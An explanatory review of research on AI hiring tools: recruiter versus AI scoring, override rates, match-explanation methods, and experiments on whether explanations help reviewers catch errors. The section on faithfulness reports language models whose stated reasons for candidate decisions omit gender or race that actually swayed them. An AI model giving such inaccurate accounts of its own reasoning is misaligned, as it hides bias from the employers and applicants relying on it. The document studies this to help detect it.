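Another possible explanation is that some managers made more exceptions because their green applicants were unusually weak. To test this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at green applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired later. These applicants stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, which suggests that the managers had made the wrong choice.

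How long someone stays is an incomplete measure of how good they are. A manager could sensibly prefer an excellent worker who leaves after a year to a poor one who stays for three. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this trade-off where they also had data on output. Still, the result comes from jobs where a short test can predict a good deal and turnover is expensive, so it may not apply to hiring a lawyer or a head of engineering.

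### Recruiters and AI scoring the same interviews

A more recent field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), compared professional recruiters with a commercial AI tool. The researchers advertised real jobs in the US for programmers, web designers and content creators. Applicants recorded answers to five interview questions, and the tool and the recruiters separately scored 1,019 of these interviews using the same criteria. The tool used only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings.

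About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. The table shows how many percentage points more or less likely each outcome was for applicants who scored one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome a year later | AI score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 |
| In work, if unemployed when applying | +7.9 | +1.2 |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 |

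The recruiters' scores predicted only the first of these better than chance. When Avery and colleagues used both scores together to predict who would get a new job, the AI score kept almost all of its effect (6.8 points) and the recruiters' score lost most of its own (0.9). The recruiters didn't see the AI's scores, so they couldn't override them. But if they had replaced the tool's ranking with their own, they would probably have chosen people who were somewhat less successful afterwards.

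The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Before collecting their data, Avery and colleagues chose to measure whether applicants got a new job and whether they left unemployment. The difference between the AI and the recruiters was significant only at the 10% level for both outcomes. It was much clearer for senior job titles, but they added that outcome later, and people with senior titles may already have had them when they applied. The AI score explained only about 2% of the variation in who got a new job.

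Getting a new job is also an imperfect sign that someone was a good candidate. Most Fortune 100 companies use this AI tool, so it may have assessed some applicants again when they applied elsewhere. If so, its scores would predict who gets hired partly because they influence hiring decisions. Job performance would be a better test.

The recruiters' scores show some familiar human weaknesses. Their marks for later answers closely followed their marks for the first one, with correlations above 0.8, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Each recruiter scored about 250 interviews over 15 days, and their scores became less useful for predicting new jobs as the day went on. It is hard to generalise from these results because there were only four recruiters, all from an outside firm that paid a fixed wage, and they would never have to work with the people they scored.

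A separate AI tool had also scored the applicants' CVs. After Avery and colleagues accounted for both interview scores, the CV score still helped predict who would get a new job, so the CVs contained useful information that neither interview score had captured. A recruiter who overrides an interview score because of something in the CV therefore has a better case than one who only disagrees about the same interview answers.

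### When the tool improves the reviewer

A reviewer can also benefit from a tool without overriding it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) describes an experiment from 2021 and 2022 in which people from the tech industry evaluated applicants for a web developer job. Evaluators who saw the applicants' names scored women substantially lower than men. The gap disappeared when the researchers hid the names, and also when evaluators saw the names along with scores from an AI tool.

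A tool's influence can make people's decisions fairer or more biased, depending on the tool. In the University of Washington experiment, biased recommendations made people's choices more biased. Here, the AI scores made evaluations fairer, presumably because the tool was less biased than the evaluators.

Recruiters at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, selected men and women more evenly than a biased tool would have, and using the tool may have helped them do so. Kaya and Bogers divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so 1 means equal chances and a lower number means women are less likely to be chosen. The ratio would have been 0.699 if recruiters had just contacted the tool's top candidates. It was 0.813 for jobs where recruiters ignored the recommendations and searched for themselves, and 0.854 where they looked at the recommendations and then searched.

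Recruiters who looked at the list improved on it in two ways. The people they chose to contact from it had a ratio of 0.791, which was better than that of the tool's top candidates. The people they later found in their own searches had a ratio of 0.876. These searches matter because they let recruiters find people the tool had not recommended.

The advantage of the combined method over unaided searching is uncertain. Kaya and Bogers report a statistically significant difference of 0.063, but the averages in their own table differ by only 0.041. The 0.063 figure matches the comparison with the candidates found in later searches. The jobs may also have differed between the two methods, because recruiters often decided whether to look at the recommendations based on the job's industry or how difficult it seemed.

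A balanced list also isn't necessarily a list of the best candidates. Jobindex has no data on who got hired, only on how candidates replied when recruiters contacted them. The share of positive replies was very slightly higher for more balanced lists, so there is no sign that recruiters achieved balance by contacting people who weren't interested.

Recruiters ignored the recommendations in 21,695 of 58,765 jobs, or 37%, and their final selections in those jobs were less balanced than in the rest. A company that counted each of those jobs as an override could still present the figure as evidence of independent human judgement.

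### What an override rate can tell an employer

An override rate mixes together good and bad overrides:

override rate = (share of recommendations that are wrong × hit rate) + (share that are right × false-alarm rate)

Two recruiters with the same override rate can have opposite effects on the number of errors. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and two recruiters each override 50, or 5%. One overrides only wrong recommendations, which cuts the number of errors to 50. The other picks 50 at random, which typically fixes five errors but reverses 45 correct recommendations, raising the number of errors to 140.

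Setting a target for overrides is a bad idea. If an employer told its recruiters to override at least 5% of recommendations, they could meet the target by choosing carefully or at random, and choosing at random is much less work. A maximum would be just as arbitrary, because a good recruiter should override more often when the tool gets worse.

The override rate is more useful when an employer knows something about the tool's accuracy. If a test has shown that a tool is wrong 10% of the time and recruiters override 1% of its recommendations, they are missing at least nine in ten of its errors. A sudden change in the rate, or a large difference between two recruiters with similar applicants, is also worth investigating.

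To find out whether overrides improve decisions, an employer has to follow what happens to the people involved, but it can follow only some of them. It normally learns nothing more about rejected candidates, whether the tool or the recruiter turned them down. Hoffman and colleagues could study some passed-over applicants only because managers later hired them.

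## How match explanations are produced and whether they are accurate

A match explanation is the set of reasons a tool shows the recruiter for a score or rank. Some tools show very little. When Privacy International tested Manatal and Talenteria, it found little or no information about how either platform scored CVs.

### What recruiters may see

The simplest explanation of a match is a list of matched and missing skills. *Developing an Intelligent Job Recommendation System Using Semantic Retrieval and Explainable AI* (2026) describes a job-search system that shows which words a query shares with a vacancy. For "remote junior data analyst London", it might show "data", "analyst", "remote" and "London". The system also compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. According to the paper, the matched words don't fully explain that comparison.

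Other tools show how much each factor raised or lowered the score. Tools that process the whole CV as text may instead highlight words using the "attention weights" inside a neural network, according to *A challenge-based survey of e-recruitment recommendation systems* (2022). These weights control how much the network draws on each word, but a word with a high weight doesn't necessarily have much effect on the final score.

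A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as two more years of experience. Software can find one by changing the inputs and recalculating the score. Language models are unreliable at writing these explanations themselves. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models suggested changes that were larger than necessary or too small to change the result.

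A tool can also show similar past candidates and what happened to them, although this can make an unfair past rejection seem to justify a new one. The design in *Toward a traceable, explainable, and fair JD/Resume recommendation system* (2022) uses current applicants instead. It compares each rejected applicant with the recommended ones, and each recommended applicant who didn't get the job with the person who did.

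Finally, a language model can write the explanation as a short paragraph. One of the prompts in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) contains two CVs and instructions to write a rationale of two or three sentences, then name the stronger match.

### How software calculates the weight of each factor

If a tool adds up points, the calculation is easy:

contribution = weight × (the candidate's value − the average value)

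Suppose a tool scores applicants for a payroll job. It gives 4 points for each year of experience, 6 for each of five required skills, and 10 for a professional certificate. The average applicant has six years of experience and three of the skills, and half the applicants have the certificate, so the average score is 47. The employer interviews everyone who scores at least 60.

One candidate has eight years of experience, four of the skills and the certificate, and should score 66. But the parser misses a job that lasted five years, so the tool counts only three years and gives the candidate 46.

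| Factor | Points per unit | Average applicant | Candidate as parsed | Contribution | Contribution without the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 4 | 6 | 3 | −12 | +8 |
| Required skills | 6 | 3 | 4 | +6 | +6 |
| Certificate | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | +5 | +5 |
| Total | | | | −1 | +19 |

Contributions depend on which applicants the tool compares the candidate with. If it compared this candidate with shortlisted applicants who averaged nine years of experience, it would show −24 for experience instead of −12, but the score would still be 46.

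The formula doesn't work when the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose a different tool adds 12 points only if an applicant has both the certificate and at least five years of experience. Neither factor adds any points alone, so it isn't obvious how to divide the 12 points between them.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, solves this by adding the factors one at a time in every possible order and averaging the results. If the certificate comes first, it adds nothing and experience then adds 12. If experience comes first, the certificate adds the 12. Each factor therefore gets an average of 6 points. The general formula is

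φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of factor i, n is the number of factors, and the sum covers every set S of the other factors. v(S) is the expected score given only the candidate's values for the factors in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the factors in S come before i. For a simple points system with unrelated factors, this formula gives the same answers as the first.

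In the tool with the 12-point bonus, the parsing error would cost the candidate the bonus, because only three years of experience would be on record. The certificate's contribution would then fall from 6 to 0, even though the parser read the certificate correctly. A recruiter who noticed this might look for a mistake in the wrong part of the CV.

Exact calculation also gets slow as factors are added, because ten factors have 1,024 possible combinations and 30 have more than a billion. Software therefore usually estimates the values. Two widely used methods are SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and LIME. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains that both fit a simple model to the way a complicated one behaves around a particular case.

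### What each explanation would show after the parsing error

The table returns to the payroll candidate whose score fell from 66 to 46.

| Explanation | What the recruiter would see | Could they notice the mistake by looking at the CV? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched and missing skills | Four skills matched, one missing | No, because the list is correct and leaves out experience |
| Weights by factor | Experience −12, skills +6, certificate +5 | Perhaps, if eight years seems too long for a negative number |
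| What would change the result | "3.5 more years of experience would reach the cut-off" | Probably, if they know roughly how much experience the cut-off requires |
| Similar past candidates | Rejected applicants with about three years of experience | Yes, if the screen shows how much experience they had |
| Written paragraph | "Good skills and a relevant certificate, but only three years of experience" | Yes, because the CV shows eight |

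In this case the paragraph is the most useful explanation because it contains a specific false statement that the recruiter can check. A weights display that showed "3 years" beside the −12 would also let the recruiter check that claim. Recruiters seem to want this kind of detail. *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023) found that recruiters would always want to check the model's claims themselves.

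The paragraph is wrong about the candidate, but it correctly reports that the tool marked the candidate down for having three years of experience. That makes it a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports the actual reasons for the tool's output.

A less faithful explanation could hide the error. Suppose the provider gives a language model the full CV and the score of 46, and asks it to explain the score. The model might write that the candidate has eight years of solid experience but little evidence of leadership. A recruiter who checked this against the CV could find that it was all true, even though leadership played no part in the score.

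### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe how a language model reaches a decision. Researchers use indirect tests that rely on different assumptions and can disagree, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

The usual way to test whether an explanation is accurate is to change one part of the input and see whether the decision and the explanation change with it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out something that affected the answer, from unsound ones, which include something that didn't affect it.

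A model's explanation can leave out a factor that affected its choice. In an older example, researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities. The model chose the older candidate 26% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

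Luo and colleagues turn this into a score by measuring how far the answers move when each factor changes and what share of the explanations cite that factor. For gender, the answers move by 0.70 − 0.26 = 0.44, and the share is 0. The score is the correlation between the two measures across all the factors. A correlation near 1 means the explanations cite the influential factors most often.

### Results from hiring tasks

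Models newer than GPT-3.5 have shown the same problem. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs for IT jobs and changed the names to suggest a different race or gender. The prompts warned against discrimination, and the more realistic versions also included details about the company or told the model to be very selective. With those versions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

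In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs changed when the name changed. Karvonen and Marks found that the model's reasoning did not mention race or gender as a factor in any of these cases. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models' explanations and scores can vary between runs, so some of the 63 decisions might have changed even with the same name. Chance is much less likely to explain the overall gap of 10 to 11 points in that test.

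Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. With details about Meta in the prompt, three leading models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, then returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. If an employer tests a tool without written reasons and then turns them on, the test results may therefore no longer apply.

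Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for hidden influences on models' hiring decisions. They gave seven models 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, all for software engineering. A separate language model suggested factors that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each CV, one with the factor and one without. The researchers counted a factor as hidden if it changed the interview rate by a statistically significant amount but the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

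Gender and race were each a hidden influence in five of the seven models. The gender effects favoured women, and the race effects favoured candidates with signs of a Black identity. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. QwQ-32B also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't ask for it. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographics much more openly than the other models, so fewer of its influences counted as hidden, but that doesn't make its decisions fairer.

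Pay estimates can favour men instead. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had models estimate a salary for each applicant and write a short rationale. In a test on 300 CVs, they changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of the four models gave the male version a higher estimate when acting as an ordinary recruiter, and one of the four did when acting as a senior HR expert.

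The wording of the rationales rarely changed in the same way. Keita and colleagues counted adjectives that suggested warmth or assertiveness, and changing the name, title and pronouns seldom had a significant effect on the counts. Counting adjectives provides weaker evidence than checking directly for references to gender, but the result suggests that an employer who compared the tone of rationales for men and women could miss a difference in pay.

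### Evidence that explanations are partly true

Mayne and colleagues make a more positive case. They argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, including employees who might leave their jobs. Other language models tried to predict the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The measure is

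gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%, because the explanation removed a quarter of the mistakes. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong.

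These results are consistent with the hiring tests. A rationale can correctly list skills and experience as the main reasons for a decision but omit the candidate's name, even if the name changes 4% of decisions. The omission hardly affects how well someone can predict the model's decisions, but it matters a great deal in a discrimination case.

The reasons a model states can also affect its decision, even when the candidate's name influences which reasons it gives. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, assess CVs for an IT job hundreds of times, then restarted its reasoning from different sentences. Once the model had written that a candidate was overqualified, it was more likely to reject them. Noting that a candidate spoke both English and Spanish often counted against them too. The candidate's apparent race and gender affected which of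 these arguments the model made.

Claims that something is missing are easier to test. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small models quiz questions with a short profile for each possible answer. The models chose an answer and said what a rejected answer's profile lacked. For about 32% of the specific claims, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Rastogi also added facts that really were missing and asked again. One group of models changed its choice more often after this than after an irrelevant sentence was added, but a second group showed no clear effect. Error rates may be quite different for CVs, but a recruiter can also check a claim like "no payroll experience" against the CV.

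Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to fit the explanation. Their software removes every factor missing from the explanation and asks the model again. On quiz questions with a planted hint, this raised the correlation between real and stated influences from about 0.3 to about 0.9. In the nursing example, this method would remove gender but leave age in whenever age appeared in the explanation. It wouldn't help the payroll candidate either, because it can't restore a job the parser has already dropped.

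### What Article 13 of the AI Act requires

Under Article 13, providers must make high-risk tools transparent enough for employers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The title of the European Commission's *Article 13* page refers to information for "deployers", here employers, so the duty doesn't cover what applicants can find out.

The provider must also supply clear, complete and correct instructions for use. "Where applicable", these must describe the tool's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and give employers the information they need to interpret that output. For a match score, that could reasonably include what it measures, which factors go into it and how much it varies between runs.

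Article 13 requires an "appropriate" type and degree of transparency. It doesn't prescribe a form of explanation or clearly require one for each candidate. Punzi and colleagues note that scoring by keyword overlap is comparatively transparent but captures less of a text's meaning than embeddings do. Article 13 doesn't require providers to choose the most transparent method, so they can use embeddings as long as employers can interpret the results.

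Article 13 also does not set a test for whether an explanation faithfully reflects how the tool calculated the score. It requires the instructions to be "correct" but has no equivalent rule for the explanation beside each applicant's name. A provider might add fluent rationales and warn in the manual that they may not reflect the actual calculation. The warning would be accurate, but the employer would still not know why the candidate scored 46, and a regulator could reasonably decide that the employer could not interpret the output.

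## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

A match explanation could help a recruiter notice that one of the tool's reasons is wrong and override the score. In the payroll example, a recruiter who compares the written paragraph with the CV finds the parsing error.

Reviewers may find an explanation persuasive whether or not it is correct. A recruiter who would have questioned a score of 46 on its own may accept it when it comes with a fluent explanation. Recruiters would then accept more of the tool's recommendations, both correct and wrong, and catch a smaller share of its errors.

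Researchers studying whether explanations help have measured whether people like the explanation, whether they trust the tool, and whether they catch its errors. In *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*, a plan for doctoral research, Schellingerhout (2024) asks how far explanations improve a real system's "perceived usefulness, transparency, and trust". Those are sensible goals for a product, but a tool could do well on all three even if recruiters caught none of its errors.

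### Early experiments and the problem of persuasion

Many early studies seemed to favour explanations, because people made better decisions with an AI that explained its answers than they did alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. With a gap that large, anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not it helped them catch the AI's errors.

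Bansal and colleagues therefore recruited 1,626 people and used AI about as accurate as they were. Some participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions like those used in US law school admissions. Within each task, some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. Everyone earned more for correct answers.

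On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and adding highlights made no significant difference (88%). Explanations did not significantly help on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw the reasons for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Highlights that a researcher picked by hand were not significantly better than the software's.

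On the book reviews, however, people who saw the AI's reasons did about 5% better when it was wrong than those who saw only its confidence. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that most people could judge correctly by themselves. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed the obvious mistakes and began to rely on the AI less.

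### What 106 experiments show on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

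| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into studying explanations. They think it matters more whether the person or the AI is better at the task, because people who are good at the task are probably also good at judging when to trust the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were worse at their task than the AI, and when they used the 85% accurate tool, they did worse than it would have done alone.

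An average like this could mean that explanations did nothing or that their good and bad effects cancelled out, as they did on the beer reviews. It also combines very different experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same set of studies and found that in most of them participants had not learned the right answer after each case.

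Where people had explanations but no such feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but that figure is uncertain (the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48) and rests on only 24 of the 370 results. None of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so the ones that offered it may have differed in other ways. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because someone who sees a reason and then the outcome can learn which kinds of reason tend to accompany mistakes. Recruiters rarely see the outcome, especially for the people they reject.

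### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

People in Bansal's experiment took only about 17 seconds to judge a beer or book review. Highlighting a few words saved them very little time, because they could check the AI by reading the review. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that many experiments had this problem, and that people would use an explanation if it made checking much easier than doing the task themselves.

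One study tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors by giving 731 participants mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named one exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

In small and medium-sized mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Following a drawn line is far easier than searching a maze of that size.

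The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants got the same route as a written list of steps ("left, up, right") and had to trace it on the maze themselves. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. In another version, the line showing the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw that version accepted a wrong answer, but there were only 15 of them. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also made people more careful.

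These results fit Dell'Acqua's model, in which reviewers check only when it is worth the effort. If the effort of reading a CV properly equals 10% of the value of a correct decision, a recruiter won't check a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. If an explanation points to the line of the CV that matters and cuts that effort to 2%, checking becomes worthwhile. An explanation that takes as long to check as the CV takes to read doesn't make the recruiter more likely to check.

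However, the researchers designed the mazes so that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A screening tool can recommend a poor candidate for reasons that are accurate and sound sensible, which leaves the recruiter with no such flaw to notice.

### The verification argument

Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. They compare the useful cases to mathematical problems whose solutions can take an enormous search to find but are quick to check.

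The same kind of explanation can pass or fail this test depending on the task. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. But an AI might also judge a film review to be positive and highlight the praise in its opening lines, when the review ends by calling the film terrible. Reading the highlighted words doesn't reveal that mistake. Fok and Weld call such explanations "plausible but wrong".

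They listed 29 earlier tests of explanations and judged that in five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people gained just as clearly from seeing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. Written explanations failed for predicting share prices but worked for trivia questions, so putting an explanation into good prose is not enough.

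The split is suspiciously neat. Fok and Weld sorted experiments whose results had already been published, and the criterion "lets people verify the answer" is vague enough that knowing the results could have influenced the sorting. The maze experiments are better evidence for the theory because Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted most of their main results in advance.

Spotting an AI's mistake also doesn't give the reviewer the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but people can always tell from its explanations whether it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% with its help (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and someone who is right half the time would reach 55%. The second person would still make far more mistakes than the first, even though both catch every error the AI makes. Similarly, a recruiter who sees that the top-ranked candidate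 is unsuitable still has to find a better one.

The theory poses a problem for hiring, because nobody can verify from a CV that someone will be good at a job. Fok and Weld make a similar point about predicting whether a person will reoffend, which depends partly on things that aren't recorded. A recruiter can verify only whether the facts the tool relied on are true and relevant to the job.

This affects their claim that, for a single decision, an explanation's verifiability matters more than its faithfulness. The claim makes sense for the Einstein question, where the sentence proves the answer however the AI found it. It works less well for the payroll candidate, because a paragraph written from the full CV can be true and easy to check and still leave the parsing error undetected. To catch that kind of error, the recruiter needs an explanation that shows what information the tool actually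 used.

### Guessing occupations from biographies

Recruiters and advertisers often infer people's occupations from short online biographies. Software that does this can make more mistakes about women in male-dominated jobs. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people correct such mistakes. They asked 600 members of the public to read 14 biographies and decide whether each one described a professor or a teacher.

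Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, eight right and six wrong. All six errors followed stereotypes, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors. A third of the participants saw no explanation. The rest saw highlighted words from one of two models that gave identical answers on these biographies. One model used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering".

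| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.5% |
| Job-related words highlighted | 56.9% |
| Gendered words highlighted | 58.0% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1%, so participants barely improved on the AI's accuracy, with or without explanations.

People who saw highlighted gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than people who saw highlighted job-related words, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. They apparently suspected gender bias, but they overrode more of the correct recommendations as well as more of the wrong ones. People who saw job-related words overrode fewer of the recommendations that were wrong about men.

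This changed how the mistakes were distributed between men and women. Without explanations, participants mislabelled 41.3% of the female professors as teachers and 21.9% of the male ones, a gap of about 19 points. The gap shrank to 9.7 points when the explanations showed gendered words, partly because participants mislabelled more of the men, and it grew when the explanations showed job-related words. An employer that tracked only the gap would conclude that the gendered explanations had helped its reviewers catch more errors, when they had mostly moved the errors from one group to the other.

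The result for job-related highlights is more worrying for anyone who relies on explanations to detect bias, because both models made the same stereotyped mistakes but these highlights made one model's mistakes look justified. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by designing explanations that hide the use of sensitive information. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people notice when a model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used a stand-in for one.

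Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer parole decisions. But as the biographies show, people can make fairer decisions overall without getting better at telling the tool's right answers from its wrong ones.

Schoeffer's participants were not recruiters, and the researchers left out biographies that were too easy. The AI was also wrong 43% of the time, far too often for a real product. A better tool would make fewer errors, and there is little reason to think that highlighting words would make those errors easier to find.

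### Explanations of job matches

The experiment closest to a recruiter's real work is small. *Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024) tested explanations of job matches on ten recruiters, ten company representatives who hire people, and ten people in the role of jobseekers. Some participants came through Randstad, a large recruitment agency.

Each recruiter had to choose the best match for a vacancy from five candidates. The company representatives did much the same, while the jobseekers chose among vacancies for an imaginary person. A model trained on data from a Chinese recruitment website had scored the matches. Beside each match, participants could see an explanation as a diagram of connections, a bar chart and a paragraph that ChatGPT had written from the model's weights.

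Everyone did the task twice with the same list. In one round the explanation used the model's real weights, and in the other the researchers replaced them with random numbers. If recruiters were using the explanations to judge the matches, the real explanations should have led to better choices.

| Ten recruiters, average | Random weights | Real weights |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the explanation (1–10) | 5.85 | 6.45 |
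| Trust in the recommendation (1–10) | 5.35 | 5.55 |
| Correctness of the choice (0–3) | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| Time taken | 299 seconds | 282 seconds |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and with ten recruiters only a very large effect would have reached significance. The other two groups also gave slightly higher ratings and made slightly worse choices when the explanations were real. The "correct" choice was the match that had gone furthest on the recruitment website, which is only a rough guide to who suited the job.

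Participants' comments while they worked are more informative than the scores. Many expected work experience to be the model's main reason, and named it as such even when the random explanation had given it less weight than average. Few noticed when the paragraph's wording changed from "very important" to "somewhat important", and only seven of the 30 changed their choice between rounds.

Most of the recruiters used the explanation as a summary of the candidate. They picked out facts, such as relevant experience, and judged their importance themselves. This independence is probably healthy when the facts are right. But a recruiter who treats the explanation as a short CV will also take a parsing error as a fact about the candidate, so the explanation repeats the error instead of helping the recruiter catch it.

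The real weights sometimes misled participants. One preferred the wrong candidate because the diagram showed a thicker line to that person. The random weights were usually more even, so participants found it easier to ignore them and use their own knowledge. The display also used only positive weights, so a strong reason against a match looked the same as a strong reason for it.

The test was demanding because both versions contained the same facts and differed only in emphasis. It therefore provides little evidence about whether recruiters would notice a false fact, but it suggests that they pay little attention to how much each factor counted, which is the information many explanation methods produce.

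### Ratings and results

Participants in these experiments often liked explanations that didn't measurably improve their accuracy. In Bansal's beer review task, 70% of people who saw the most carefully made explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. On the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. The explanations didn't make people significantly more accurate on either task.

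Trust had more effect on behaviour. Schoeffer's participants rated the AI's fairness at 3.5 out of 5 when its explanations showed job-related words and 2.5 when they showed gendered ones, although the recommendations were the same. Participants who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%. The balance between good and bad overrides was about the same at every level of trust. The explanations therefore changed how readily people overrode the AI but had little effect on how well they detected its errors.

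A survey in which recruiters call a tool's explanations helpful is therefore no evidence that they catch its mistakes. The format people prefer is also a poor guide to which one helps them do so. People using job-matching systems strongly prefer simple text to technical diagrams, according to Data Skeptic's *Healthy Friction in Job Recommender Systems*, a podcast interview with Schellingerhout. But in the mazes, a drawn line helped and written directions did not. Text may well work better in hiring, since CVs are also text, but an employer can find out only by planting errors and counting how many its recruiters catch.

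### A recruiter with the CV open

Gaube and colleagues say that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, on the reviewer's ability, and on whether the available ways of intervening work. An explanation can make errors easier to detect. To help a recruiter do this, it should contain a specific claim that the recruiter can check against the CV, such as "three years of payroll experience". "Strong communicator" gives the recruiter nothing to check, and "experience −12" gives very little.

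The recruiter also needs the original résumé. Some dashboards show the parsed profile first. If the parser has left a job out, the profile and the explanation will contain the same error, so comparing them won't reveal it.

Recruiters need to be able to check explanations quickly. Kaya and Bogers report that recruiters at Jobindex view about 106 CVs for each job but click on only about 24. Reading all 106 at two minutes each would take three and a half hours. If each explanation quoted the relevant line and the recruiter spent ten seconds comparing it with the CV, checking all 106 would take about 18 minutes. Schellingerhout's participants asked for this kind of explanation, with exact phrases from the CV set against the vacancy's requirements, especially for strict requirements such as a minimum level of education.

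A claim that something is missing from a CV is harder to check than a claim that something is there. A tool can point to the line where it found three years of experience, but there is no line to point to when a certificate is missing. The recruiter has to search the whole CV, perhaps for several names of the same qualification. These claims are worth the effort of checking because they are often the reason for a rejection and, as Rastogi found with small models, they can be false.

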